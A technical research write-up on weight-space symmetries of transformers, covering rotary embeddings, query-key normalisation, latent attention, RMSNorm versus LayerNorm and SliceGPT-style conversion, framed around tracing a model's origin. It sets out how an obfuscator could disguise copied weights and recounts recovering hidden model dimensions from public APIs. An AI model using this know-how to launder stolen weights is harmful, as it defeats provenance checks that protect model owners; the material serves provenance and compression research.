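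Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*, used one rotation per key head to align Tulu3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two models fine-tuned from the same base. They then transferred reasoning skills to Tulu3 by adding a difference of weights. Alignment raised the average score on six benchmarks from 63.3% to 64.4%. However, their method picks the best orthogonal matrix for each group without restricting it to the rotary planes, so the alignment isn't an exact symmetry for Llama 3.1. This mismatch probably did little harm, because the models' shared base should keep the best rotation close to the identity.

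An exact version would be simple. If the 2×2 block of their matching matrix for one plane has rows (a, b) and (c, d), the best rotation angle θ for that plane has cos θ and sin θ proportional to a + d and c − b, respectively.

### Unrotated coordinates and repeated frequencies

Some models rotate only part of each head, which is equivalent to giving the remaining coordinates frequency zero. If N is a block of M that takes input from a rotated plane and adds to unrotated coordinates, commuting requires N R(θ) = N, or N(R(θ) − I) = 0. The matrix R(θ) − I is invertible for every rotary frequency, so N must be zero. The same argument rules out blocks in the other direction. On the unrotated coordinates the rotation is the identity, which commutes with every matrix, so M can act there as any invertible matrix. A head with r rotated and u unrotated coordinates therefore has r + u² free parameters.

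If two planes share a frequency, a symmetry can mix them. The equation 2 cos θ_k · N = 2 cos θ_j · N no longer forces N to be zero, but N must still commute with the rotation, so it has the form aI + bJ. As Yao and colleagues note, m planes with the same frequency have the freedom GL_m(C), the group of invertible m × m complex matrices. This group has 2m² real parameters, compared with 2m when the frequencies are distinct.

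| Head with d_h = 128 | Free query-key parameters |
|---|---|
| All coordinates rotated, distinct frequencies | 128 |
| Half the coordinates rotated | 64 + 64² = 4,160 |
| All coordinates rotated at one frequency | 2 × 64² = 8,192 |
| A quarter of the coordinates rotated | 32 + 96² = 9,248 |
| No rotary embedding | 128² = 16,384 |

The standard frequencies are all distinct, so the third row is mainly a warning to anyone designing a new embedding. The other rows describe real designs. Pythia models rotate a quarter of each head's dimensions, and Llama 4 omits rotary embeddings from every fourth layer. Morrow (2026) points out in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that removing the position encoding restores the full invertible group. When d_h = 128, one layer without position encoding has as much query-key freedom as 128 fully rotary layers with the same number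 of heads.

Li and Shen found that switching off their query-key transformation made no difference when merging Pythia-160M models. The limits that rotary embeddings place on this transformation can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia rotates only part of each head. A Pythia-160M head has 64 coordinates and rotates 16, so the transformation still has 16 + 48² = 2,320 free parameters out of a possible 4,096.

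### Biases

Without a rotary embedding, the softmax cancels the key bias b_K, as Morrow also shows. The query bias b_Q does affect the attention weights, because the term it adds to the logit, b_Qᵀ W_K x_n, differs from key to key.

A rotary embedding prevents this cancellation only in the coordinates it rotates. If a model rotates only part of each head, the unrotated entries of the key bias still don't affect the output. Pythia rotates a quarter of each head, so the other three quarters of its key-bias entries are arbitrary, and a tracer should ignore them.

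The value bias has a freedom that doesn't depend on position encoding. Attention weights sum to one, so the value bias adds the constant W_O b_V to the output for every token. If the layer also has an output bias b_O, adding c to b_V and subtracting W_O c from b_O leaves the layer's output unchanged. Qwen2.5 has query, key and value biases but no output bias, so it lacks this freedom.

In a rotary model with RMSNorm, query and key biases are useful evidence of the model's origin. Let b_Q,j and b_K,j be their entries in plane j. A commutant matrix changes both vectors but preserves the products b_Q,jᵀ b_K,j and b_Q,jᵀ J b_K,j, for the same reason that it preserves the logits. Relabelling the residual stream does not affect these products, because biases have no stream coordinates. A query head with 64 planes therefore gives 128 numbers that someone tracing the model can compare directly with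 another model's, once the heads are in the same order.

### Rescaling under query-key normalisation

Many recent models, including Qwen3, apply an RMSNorm to queries and keys before the rotary embedding, mostly to keep the logits from growing too large in training. Following the split in Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, write this as a fixed gain and a scalar that depends on the token. With z = W_Q x, the query is

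q = D_Q z / rms(z), where rms(z) = √(mean of z_i² + ε).

D_Q and D_K are the diagonal matrices of query and key gains, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

If ε were zero, multiplying W_Q by any c > 0 would multiply both z and rms(z) by c and leave the query unchanged, so the keys would need no correction. When the normalisation acts on each head separately, each query head's W_Q and each key head's W_K could therefore be scaled independently. Without normalisation, multiplying W_Q by c requires dividing W_K by c.

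In practice ε is positive, so this is only nearly exact. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves that once the unnormalized query is large compared with ε, the effect of an input's magnitude on the attention score falls as the inverse cube of that magnitude. The projections there have no bias, so scaling the input has the same effect as scaling W_Q. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and a typical z with a root mean square of 1, doubling W_Q lengthens the normalized query by about 4 parts in 10 million, far less than 16-bit rounding error. Dividing W_Q by 1,000 would shorten it by 29%, so an obfuscator can enlarge these matrices almost freely but can't shrink them without limit.

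### Rotations under query-key normalisation

Chen, Egiazarian and colleagues (2026), in *WUSH-KV*, wanted to transform keys so that rounding them to a few bits causes little error. Ideally they would fold the transformation into W_K, where it adds no computation at run time. With the gains fixed, a matrix T can pass through the normalisation only if it preserves every vector's length and commutes with the gains. To pass through the rotary embedding as well, it must be a rotation in each plane. Rotating by α commutes with unequal gains g_1 and g_2 only if g_1 sin α = g_2 sin α, so α is 0 or 180 degrees.

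For generic gains, this leaves only plus or minus the identity in each plane, with the same signs for queries and keys. Chen and colleagues call these sign flips trivial because they don't change the size of any coordinate. They therefore apply their key transformation after the rotary embedding, which takes d_h² multiplications for each new query and key.

The flips can do much to hide a model's origin. A head with 64 planes has 2⁶⁴ combinations of flips, and flipping planes that hold half of W_Q's squared norm reduces its cosine similarity with the original to zero.

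Chen and colleagues mention that more transformations might fold in if the gains could change too, but they don't pursue it. An obfuscator can rewrite the gains, since they are weights like any others. To find what this allows, take ε = 0 and let W_Q become O W_Q and W_K become P W_K, with new gains D_Q′ and D_K′. The logits are the same for all inputs only if O and P preserve lengths up to a constant factor, which the normalisation removes, so O and P can be orthogonal. The remaining condition is

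Oᵀ D_Q′ R(Δ) D_K′ P = D_Q R(Δ) D_K at every offset Δ.

Define X = D_Q⁻¹ Oᵀ D_Q′, assuming that no gain is zero. The condition then says that X is in the commutant and that D_K′ P = X⁻¹ D_K. In one plane, X has rows (a, −b) and (b, a), so D_Q X has columns (g_1 a, g_2 b) and (−g_1 b, g_2 a). D_Q X also equals Oᵀ D_Q′, whose columns are perpendicular, so

ab(g_2² − g_1²) = 0.

If the two gains differ in size, either b = 0 or a = 0. When b = 0, the plane's query gains are multiplied by a factor and its key gains are divided by the same factor. When a = 0, the plane makes a quarter turn and its two gains swap places, with the same optional scaling. A row of W_Q or W_K can also change sign if its gain does. Every angle becomes available again only if the two query gains are equal in size and the two key gains are too.

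The table shows a numerical check of this for a head with a single plane. The normalised query is (1, 1) and the normalised key is (1.4, 0.2) before the gains are applied. The query gains are (2, 1) and the key gains are (1, 3).

| Change | New query | New key | Logit at 0° | Logit at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1.4, 0.6) | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| W_Q doubled | (2, 1) | (1.4, 0.6) | 3.4 | 0.2 |
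| Half turn of both | (−2, −1) | (−1.4, −0.6) | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Quarter turn of both, old gains | (−2, 1) | (−0.2, 4.2) | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| Quarter turn of both, gains swapped | (−1, 2) | (−0.6, 1.4) | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Query gains doubled, key gains halved | (4, 2) | (0.7, 0.3) | 3.4 | 0.2 |

Han and colleagues note that implementations commonly share one set of gains across all heads in a layer. The scales and swaps must then be the same in every head, so swapping a plane's gains in one head requires swapping them in all the others. The sign in each plane can still be chosen separately for each key head, together with the queries that use it. An obfuscator can therefore rotate every plane of every head by a quarter turn and swap the shared gains, which makes the cosine similarity between the old and new W_Q exactly zero, as quarter turns do without normalisation.

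*SwiftQK* (Kim, Han and Kim, 2026) describes other models, OLMoE, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, that normalise the queries of all heads together using one root mean square. Multiplying a single head's W_Q by c would change this denominator for every head, by an amount that varies with the token. The query matrix can therefore only be rescaled as a whole, and the same is true of the key matrix. But each coordinate of each head has its own gain, so the reciprocal gain changes can differ between key heads.

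The counts below give the continuous freedom of a fully rotary layer with 32 query heads, 8 key heads and d_h = 128, the shape of a layer in Qwen3-8B. They ignore ε and assume unequal gains.

| Normalisation of queries and keys | Where the freedom comes from | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | One commutant matrix per key head | 1,024 |
| Per head, gains fixed | One scale for each of 40 matrices | 40 |
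| Per head, shared gains rewritten | 40 scales and 64 gain factors | 104 |
| Whole layer, separate gains rewritten | 2 scales and 8 × 64 gain factors | 514 |

### Multi-head latent attention

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token, called the latent, instead of separate keys and values for each head. *QuantMLA* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K3, LongCat-2.0 and GLM-5.3 among the models that use it. In DeepSeek-V3, the latent has 512 coordinates. Each head multiplies the latent by its own matrices to get its values and the content part of its keys, which has no rotary embedding. A separate key of 64 coordinates, shared by all heads, carries position. The logit is the sum of a content product and a rotary product.

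The rotary path works like grouped-query attention with a single group. Su and colleagues show that each of its planes can have a rotation and a reciprocal scale, which fold into the projections and their biases. These transformations again form the commutant. Since all heads share the same rotary key, the whole layer has one matrix from the commutant, with 64 free parameters.

On the content path, a head's query matrix multiplies directly with the matrix that expands the latent into its content key. Any invertible 128 × 128 matrix can be inserted between them, along with its inverse, without changing the attention scores, and each head can have a different one. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads per layer, which gives about 2.1 million free parameters per layer. Moving position into a separate path restores nearly all the query-key freedom that a rotary embedding normally removes.

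The latent can also be rotated and rescaled without changing the model's function. An RMSNorm follows the matrix that produces the latent, and RMSNorm without gains commutes with rotations. Su and colleagues therefore move the gains into the matrices that expand the latent, rotate the latent by multiplying the matrix that produces it by an orthogonal one, and undo the rotation in the expanding matrices. They store a new positive scale for each coordinate as the new gains. For 512 coordinates, this adds 130,816 free parameters for the rotation and 512 for the scales. The rotation must be the same for keys and values in all heads, since they all come from one latent.

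Across six models, Su and colleagues found that errors of equal relative size in the stored vectors distorted the attention output 1.9 to 6.9 times as much on the rotary path as on the content path. They introduced these errors by quantisation, but an invalid change of weights would disturb the same 64 rotary coordinates.

Query-key normalisation would remove most of the content path's freedom. Han and colleagues proposed normalising the content and rotary parts separately, and tested this on models with 400 million parameters. The content path has no rotation between the query and key gains, so they act only through their product D_Q D_K. For generic gains, the condition Oᵀ D_Q′ D_K′ P = D_Q D_K allows only reorderings of coordinates, sign changes and reciprocal changes to the gains. Apart from the overall scales of the matrices, a head with its own gains would have 128 continuous symmetry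 parameters instead of 16,384.

### Slow planes and nearly exact changes

How long a text must be to expose a forbidden change in a slow plane depends on the base. In one plane at relative angle φ, the logit is

qᵀ R(φ) k = cos φ · qᵀk + sin φ · qᵀJk.

Any invertible M preserves qᵀk, so a forbidden change affects only the second term, and the resulting error is proportional to sin φ. For instance, a reflection reverses the sign of the second term, which changes the logit by at most 2 sin φ times the product of the query's and key's lengths in that plane, before the division by √d_h.

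Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000. For d_h = 128, the slowest plane then turns 500,000^(−126/128) radians per token, or about 2.5 millionths of a radian. It turns about 0.02 radians, just over one degree, over 8,192 tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives a formula for standard rotary embeddings with a base of 10,000, which would turn the same plane 0.95 radians over that distance.

| Distance between tokens | Angle of the slowest plane, base 500,000 | Largest change from a reflection, relative to the two lengths |
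|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| 8,192 | 0.020 | 4% |
| 131,072 | 0.322 | 63% |

The change at 800 tokens is about as large as the rounding error in bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which developers usually publish weights. It may be hard to detect even with long prompts. Llama 3.1 accepts up to 131,072 tokens, but it divides its slowest frequencies by eight, so a reflection in the slowest plane changes the logit by at most 8% over the entire range.

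Several slow planes together behave almost like unrotated coordinates. With a base of 500,000, the eight slowest planes each turn less than 0.1 radians over 8,192 tokens. The exact symmetry has 16 free parameters in these planes, but an obfuscator who accepts small errors could apply any well-conditioned 16 × 16 matrix to their coordinates, giving 256 free parameters. If the matrix is orthogonal, the error at a distance of 8,192 tokens is at most about 20% of the product of the query's and key's lengths within those coordinates. The key bias can also be changed almost freely in these planes, because what it adds to the logits hardly varies over a short text.

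Someone tracing a model's origin by comparing only exact invariants could therefore miss a disguised copy whose slow planes no longer match. Comparing the fast planes separately avoids this, because a change there that isn't an exact symmetry alters the logits at distances of only a few tokens.

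## Which changes to the residual stream pass through RMSNorm and LayerNorm as stored?

Changes to queries and keys stay inside an attention layer, but changing the coordinates of the residual stream affects every block, and the change must pass through the normalisation before each attention and feed-forward layer. Which coordinate changes remain exact symmetries depends on the learned gains and, in LayerNorm, on the mean subtraction.

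### The two normalisations

For a vector x with d coordinates and mean μ, the normalisations compute

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √(mean of x_i² + ε)

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ1) / √(mean of (x_i − μ)² + ε) + β.

Here g holds the gains, β holds the learned biases or offsets, **1** (written as 1 in formulas) is the all-ones vector, and ε is a small constant, as in query-key normalisation.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) splits LayerNorm into simpler steps. Multiplying x by the matrix C = I − 11ᵀ/d subtracts the mean. An RMSNorm without gains then divides the result by its root mean square, which is the standard deviation of x. The last step multiplies by g and adds β.

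Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe the same steps geometrically in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. The vector μ1 is the projection of x onto the all-ones direction, so subtracting the mean removes exactly that component. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales the remainder to length √d, ignoring ε.

A matrix Q passes through a normalisation if normalising Qx gives Q times the original output. The gains and offsets may change to make this hold, since they are weights too. Every matrix applied to the output then needs the same correction, Q⁻¹.

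### RMSNorm without gains

Every orthogonal matrix Q passes through an RMSNorm that has no gains. Qx has the same length as x and therefore the same root mean square, so dividing by the root mean square before or after multiplying by Q gives the same vector. The constant ε in the denominator makes no difference, because the denominator still depends only on the length. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to show that nobody can recover a model's final matrix exactly from its outputs, since rotated copies of the model give the same outputs.

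Almost no other linear change passes through RMSNorm. Let N be RMSNorm without gains, take ε = 0, and suppose that N(Mx) = M′N(x) for every x. Then Mx and M′x always point in the same direction, which is possible only if M′ is a positive multiple of M. Comparing lengths shows that M is an orthogonal matrix times a positive number. That number rescales the whole stream uniformly, and the normalisation cancels it. With a positive ε, the cancellation is only nearly exact, as it is for queries and keys.

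The same Q must apply throughout the network. Suppose the stream z becomes Qz, and a layer's contribution a becomes Pa. The next layer then receives Qz + Pa, which equals a single matrix times z + a for every z and a only if P = Q. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, therefore requires one shared rotation for the embeddings, all the layers and the final reading matrix. *GradMetaNet* (2025) finds the same constraint for permutations. van Nierop shows that separate rotations would be possible if every skip connection, the path that carries the stream past a layer, had its own matrix, but ordinary transformers have no such matrices.

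To apply Q, one multiplies every embedding vector by Q, replaces each writing matrix W with QW and each reading matrix W with WQᵀ, and multiplies the biases of the writing matrices by Q. The biases of the reading matrices do not change.

### What the gains allow

Let D be the diagonal matrix of gains and D′ its replacement. RMSNorm now computes D N(x), so Q passes through if D′Q N(x) = QD N(x) for every x. This means D′Q = QD, or, entry by entry,

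(g′_i − g_j) Q_ij = 0.

If row i of Q has nonzero entries in columns j and k, then g_j and g_k both equal g′_i. When all the gains differ, each row therefore has only one nonzero entry. Since Q is orthogonal, that entry is 1 or −1, so Q is a signed permutation. The gains move with their coordinates but keep their signs, because any sign changes are already applied to x.

A model with L blocks has 2L + 1 of these normalisations, two per block and one at the end. They all share the same Q, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains match in every normalisation. Sweeney proves that if no two coordinates have matching gains throughout, the signed permutations are the only orthogonal matrices that pass through the normalisations as stored. There are 2^d · d! of them, and for d = 4,096 the factor d! alone has about 13,000 digits.

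Training creates this restriction. Gains usually start at one, so every rotation passes through the norms of a newly initialised model. Some architectures avoid the restriction by design. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), for example, uses an RMSNorm whose single scalar gain commutes with every matrix.

Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public checkpoints for exact ties. No two coordinates in any checkpoint had equal gains in every normalisation, although many coordinates had equal gains within a single one.

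| Checkpoint | Largest group with equal gains in one normalisation | Normalisations | Width d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 345 | 33 | 2,048 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 308 | 33 | 2,048 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 124 | 65 | 960 |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 108 | 65 | 960 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2 | 45 | 2,048 |

Large groups of equal gains within one normalisation probably come from the number format. Bfloat16 has only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so thousands of similar gains must often coincide. A pair that matches in one normalisation nearly always differs in another. The census covers only small models from three families, but larger models usually have more normalisations, so a pair is even less likely to match in all of them.

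If k coordinates had equal gains everywhere, any orthogonal k × k matrix could mix them. If the gains are only nearly equal, no mixing is exact, but a small rotation between two such coordinates would cause little error.

Sweeney's theorem does not limit an obfuscator to signed permutations. It describes changes that come out of the normalisation unaltered, and Sweeney notes that it does not classify every set of weights with the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues keep all the stored gains and still use an arbitrary orthogonal Q. They replace each reading matrix W with W D Qᵀ D⁻¹, using the gains of the normalisation in front of it. The changed layer computes

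W D Qᵀ D⁻¹ · D Q N(x) = W D N(x),

which is the original result. This requires nonzero gains and a separate correction for each normalisation. Gain absorption opens up the same rotations by multiplying the gains into the reading matrices first.

The signed permutations matter most to people who need each coordinate to remain identifiable, for instance because they have labelled what it means. A general rotation spreads each old coordinate over many new ones.

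### What mean subtraction forbids

In LayerNorm, Q must also pass through the mean subtraction, which sends the all-ones vector 1 to zero. The mean subtraction must therefore send Q1 to zero too. Only multiples of the all-ones vector go to zero, and Q preserves length, so Q1 is either the all-ones vector or its negative.

For a signed permutation, Q1 is the list of signs, so all the signs must be equal. This leaves the permutations, with an optional sign flip of the whole stream, which also changes the sign of every offset. Sweeney proves that these are all the signed permutations that LayerNorm allows with its gains left in place. The group has 2 · d! elements, so LayerNorm rules out nearly all the sign patterns that RMSNorm allows.

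Setting the gains to one and the offsets to zero isolates the effect of mean subtraction. An orthogonal matrix then passes through LayerNorm if and only if it maps the all-ones vector to itself or its negative. This condition is sufficient because, as *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes, the mean and standard deviation depend on x only through its inner products with the all-ones vector and with itself. An orthogonal matrix that fixes the all-ones vector preserves both inner products. If the matrix reverses that vector, the mean changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same, so the matrix still passes.

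These matrices can freely rotate and reflect the remaining d − 1 dimensions. They form the group O(d − 1), together with an overall sign. The full orthogonal group has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters and O(d − 1) has (d − 1)(d − 2)/2, so mean subtraction removes d − 1 free parameters, the number needed to specify where a rotation sends the all-ones direction.

| Normalisation | All gains equal to one | Generic gains left in place |
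|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, d = 4,096 | All orthogonal matrices: 8,386,560 free parameters | Signed permutations: 0 |
| LayerNorm, d = 4,096 | Those that keep the all-ones direction: 8,382,465 | Permutations and one global sign: 0 |

Mean subtraction removes 4,095 of 8,386,560 parameters, or one in 2,048. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) is right that LayerNorm doesn't commute with arbitrary orthogonal matrices, because mean subtraction singles out the all-ones direction. A random rotation will almost certainly fail to commute, but a very large continuous family of rotations still works. The gains, not mean subtraction, remove most of the freedom in the table.

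Tran and colleagues, who settled the symmetries of plain attention in a 2024 paper, give an equivalent theorem there. They treat LayerNorm, without gains or offsets, as a projection followed by a rescaling to length √d. An invertible matrix Q commutes with both steps if and only if it is orthogonal and all its row and column sums are equal. The row sums are the entries of Q1, where 1 is the all-ones vector, so equal row sums mean that Q maps this vector to a multiple of itself. Because Q preserves length, the common sum must be 1 or −1.

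When the sums are 1, they also describe the matrix as a 1 followed by an orthogonal block X of size d − 1. Their formula needs a change of basis that they don't write out. In full, it is

Q = U · diag(1, X) · Uᵀ,

where U is an orthogonal matrix whose first column is the all-ones vector divided by √d. In the original coordinates, diag(1, X) itself generally has unequal row sums and fails.

van Nierop arrives at SO(d − 1), the rotations that fix the all-ones vector. This leaves out reflections and the global sign, which adds no continuous parameters. The derivation also sets the learned gains aside, so with generic gains these rotations need corrections in the reading matrices like those of Carlini and colleagues.

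### A worked example

The vector x = (3, 1, 2) has mean 2. With all gains one, no offsets and ε = 0, LayerNorm maps x to (1.22, −1.22, 0) and RMSNorm maps it to (1.39, 0.46, 0.93). The table compares two changes to x. For each, the needed output is the original output with the same change applied.

| Change | New vector | LayerNorm: needed | LayerNorm: obtained | RMSNorm: needed | RMSNorm: obtained |
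|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first sign | (−3, 1, 2) | (−1.22, −1.22, 0) | (−1.39, 0.46, 0.93) | (−1.39, 0.46, 0.93) | (−1.39, 0.46, 0.93) |
| Quarter turn about (1, 1, 1) | (2.58, 2.58, 0.85) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) | (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) | (1.19, 1.19, 0.39) | (1.19, 1.19, 0.39) |

Flipping the first sign changes the mean from 2 to 0, so LayerNorm subtracts 0 and its output is wrong. RMSNorm still works because it doesn't use the mean and the flip doesn't change the vector's length.

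The quarter turn keeps the mean at 2, so both normalisations give the needed output. Its matrix has rows (0.33, −0.24, 0.91), (0.91, 0.33, −0.24) and (−0.24, 0.91, 0.33). Each row sums to one, but the matrix still mixes all three coordinates. With gains of 1, 2 and 3, the sign flip would still pass through RMSNorm, but the quarter turn would not pass through either normalisation.

### The direction that LayerNorm erases

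Mean subtraction also allows a change that RMSNorm doesn't. LayerNorm removes anything that a layer adds along the all-ones direction before another layer receives it. For example, adding 5 to every coordinate of x gives (8, 6, 7), for which LayerNorm still returns (1.22, −1.22, 0), but RMSNorm's output changes to (1.14, 0.85, 0.99).

A writing matrix W can therefore become W + 1aᵀ for any vector a, which adds the same number to every entry in a column. Each writing matrix can have its own a, because none of these additions reaches a reading matrix. For the same reason, a constant can be added to every entry of a writing bias. If the model uses separate matrices for its embeddings and its final scores, one can also add a different multiple of the all-ones vector to each token's embedding.

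These changes are exact even with generic gains, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before applying the gains. They require a LayerNorm in front of every reading matrix, including the last. In a block with d = 4,096, attention heads whose combined width is also 4,096, and d_ff = 16,384, the two writing matrices have 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 free parameters of this kind. That is about five times as many as mean subtraction removes from the rotations of the whole stream.

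An obfuscator could make a large enough that the added numbers dominate a direct comparison of the weights. Only rounding limits the size of a, because subtracting a huge mean destroys the small differences that the model's output depends on. Someone tracing the model can undo the disguise by subtracting the mean from each column of every writing matrix, which leaves CW, a matrix that does not depend on a.

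Reading matrices have a matching freedom, because the entries of the normalised vector n sum to zero before the gains g are applied. If u is the vector of reciprocal gains, (1/g_1, …, 1/g_d), then u · (g ⊙ n) is the sum of the entries of n, which is zero. Adding cu to any row of a reading matrix therefore changes that row's output only by the constant c(u · β), which the matrix's bias can cancel if it has one.

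In trained models, little of the residual stream lies along the all-ones direction. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector. In six of them, including two that use RMSNorm, the average angle was within 1.3 degrees of 90 degrees. In GPT-2 XL it was 101.5 degrees, which puts about 4% of the squared length along the all-ones direction.

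They conclude that mean subtraction is redundant when a model runs. This may be true in the coordinates in which the model was trained, but it doesn't make arbitrary rotations exact. After a rotation Q, mean subtraction removes the component that lay along Qᵀ1 before the rotation, which may carry useful information. If that direction is unrelated to the vector, the component is typically about 1/√d of the vector's length, or 1.6% for d = 4,096. Such errors recur at every normalisation, and in Sweeney's test independent sign flips changed GPT-2's logits by up to 105.8.

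The direction that LayerNorm erases can be detected from a model's logits. After the final LayerNorm, every normalised vector lies in a space of d − 1 dimensions, apart from a constant offset. Subtracting the average logit vector removes that offset, so the remaining logit vectors span at most d − 1 dimensions, whereas with RMSNorm they can span d. Carlini and colleagues found the missing dimension in GPT-2 and Pythia models, which use LayerNorm, but not in LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm.

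They also found the missing dimension in OpenAI's ada and babbage models, using only log-probabilities from the public interface. To check for false alarms, they tested Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with biases, and found no missing dimension. The test always worked in 32-bit arithmetic but needed adjustments at lower precision. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make this kind of extraction harder. An obfuscator who uses only exact weight symmetries cannot hide the missing dimension, because those symmetries leave every logit unchanged.

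## How does converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm free the rotations, and where does it fail?

LayerNorm commutes with very few linear transformations of the residual stream, because it subtracts the mean and multiplies by learned gains. Both operations are linear, so the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb them. This leaves an RMSNorm without gains, which commutes with every orthogonal matrix. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) describes this conversion as the first stage of a method for shrinking models. The method then rotates the residual stream so that some coordinates matter little, and deletes them.

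### The conversion, step by step

LayerNorm(x) equals D N(Cx) + β, where C = I − 11ᵀ/d subtracts the mean, N is RMSNorm without gains, D is the diagonal matrix of gains and β holds the offsets. Converting LayerNorm to RMSNorm takes three steps, and a fourth step applies the rotation.

1. Centre everything that enters the stream. Replace each embedding vector e with Ce, each writing matrix W with CW, and each writing bias b with Cb.
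2. Absorb the gains and offsets. Replace each reading matrix W with WD and its bias b with b + Wβ, using the D and β of the normalisation in front of it.
3. Replace every LayerNorm with N.
4. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q. Multiply the centred embeddings, writing matrices and writing biases by Q on the left, and the new reading matrices by Qᵀ on the right.

Step 2 has to change every matrix that takes a normalisation's output as input. The query, key and value matrices share one normalisation, and the gate and up matrices share another. The output head, which produces the scores for the next token, follows the final normalisation. A model that already uses RMSNorm, such as Llama, needs only the gain absorption in step 2 before it can be rotated.

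The *SliceGPT* description covers the mean subtraction and the gains but not the offsets. *GLF-Q* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on quantising vision transformers, gives the full version with offsets and biases. It also centres the position embeddings, which the model adds to the stream just as it adds token embeddings.

The constant in step 3 depends on how RMSNorm is defined. Ashkboos and colleagues define it as division by a vector's length, so their formula for LayerNorm needs an extra factor of √d. Standard code divides by the root mean square, which already includes that factor. When d = 4,096, applying the factor twice or not at all would make every normalised vector 64 times too large or too small. The small constant ε keeps its value under the standard definition, because the mean square of a centred vector is its variance.

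### Why the output stays the same

Let z be the stream at some point in the original model. The stream at the same point in the converted model is Cz. Step 1 makes this true of the embeddings. If it is true on entry to a layer, each reading matrix computes

WD N(Cz) + b + Wβ = W(D N(Cz) + β) + b = W LayerNorm(z) + b,

which is what it computed before the conversion. Everything inside the layer therefore has its old value. Where the original layer adds a vector a to the stream, the converted layer adds Ca, and Cz + Ca = C(z + a). The claim then holds on entry to the next layer too, and so on up to the output head, which produces the same scores.

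The conversion is not itself an exact weight symmetry, because C has no inverse. It erases the average of each column of the writing matrices, so two LayerNorm models that differ only in those averages convert to the same RMSNorm model. The rotation in step 4 is an exact weight symmetry, but of the new RMSNorm architecture.

The table follows one token through a three-dimensional example with ε = 0. The stream is the sum of an embedding and a vector from one earlier layer, and one row of a reading matrix takes its input from this sum. Q has rows (0.6, −0.8, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

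| Quantity | LayerNorm model | After conversion | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 1, 2) | (1, −1, 0) | (1.4, 0.2, 0) |
| Vector from the earlier layer | (4, 3, 2) | (1, 0, −1) | (0.6, 0.8, −1) |
| Stream | (7, 4, 4) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 1, −1) |
| Normalised, before gains | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) | (1.41, 0.71, −0.71) |
| Gains | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
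| Offsets | (1, 0, −1) | None | None |
| Row of the reading matrix | (2, 1, −1) | (2, 2, −3) | (−0.4, 2.8, −3) |
| Reading bias | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Output | 7.04 | 7.04 | 7.04 |

Leaving out the centring in step 1 would give RMSNorm the vector (7, 4, 4) and change the output to 5.42. Keeping LayerNorm's mean subtraction after the rotation would also change the output, to 7.83, because the rotated stream has a mean of 2/3.

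### One rotation for the whole model

Ashkboos and colleagues state as a theorem that if every normalisation in a transformer is an RMSNorm without gains, applying step 4 with any orthogonal d × d matrix Q leaves the output unchanged for every input. (They treat vectors as rows, so Q and Qᵀ are swapped in their formulas.) The proof repeats the induction above with Q in place of C and uses the fact that N(Qx) = QN(x).

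*ARO* gives slightly different conditions for exact invariance, and they are too loose. It accepts a LayerNorm with unit gains, but that LayerNorm still subtracts the mean, so only rotations that preserve the all-ones direction are exact symmetries.

Absorbing the gains into the reading matrices also requires the skip connection to bypass the normalisation, a condition that the *SliceGPT* pseudocode doesn't show. Llama 2 and most later models meet it. The pseudocode instead adds each layer's output to the normalised vector, as BERT and the original transformer do. In BERT, the gains also multiply the vector that the skip connection carries onwards, so moving them into the reading matrices would remove them from the skip path. The rotation theorem holds for both designs because it assumes that there are no gains.

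### Why each layer cannot have its own rotation

*SliceGPT* uses a separate rotation at each block instead of one shared rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted to align the coordinates with the principal components of the residual stream, the directions in which it varies most, and found that these differ from block to block.

A layer's contribution must be in the same coordinates as the stream it joins. If the stream enters as Q_1 z and the layer adds Q_2 a, the skip connection therefore has to apply the matrix Q_2 Q_1ᵀ first:

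Q_2 Q_1ᵀ · Q_1 z + Q_2 a = Q_2 (z + a).

Ordinary skip connections have no weights that could absorb this matrix, so the model must store it and multiply by it for every token. This changes the architecture in a way that an obfuscator would find hard to explain. A model shaped like Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, two skip connections per block and d = 4,096, so the extra matrices would add about 1.07 billion parameters, or 13% of the original count.

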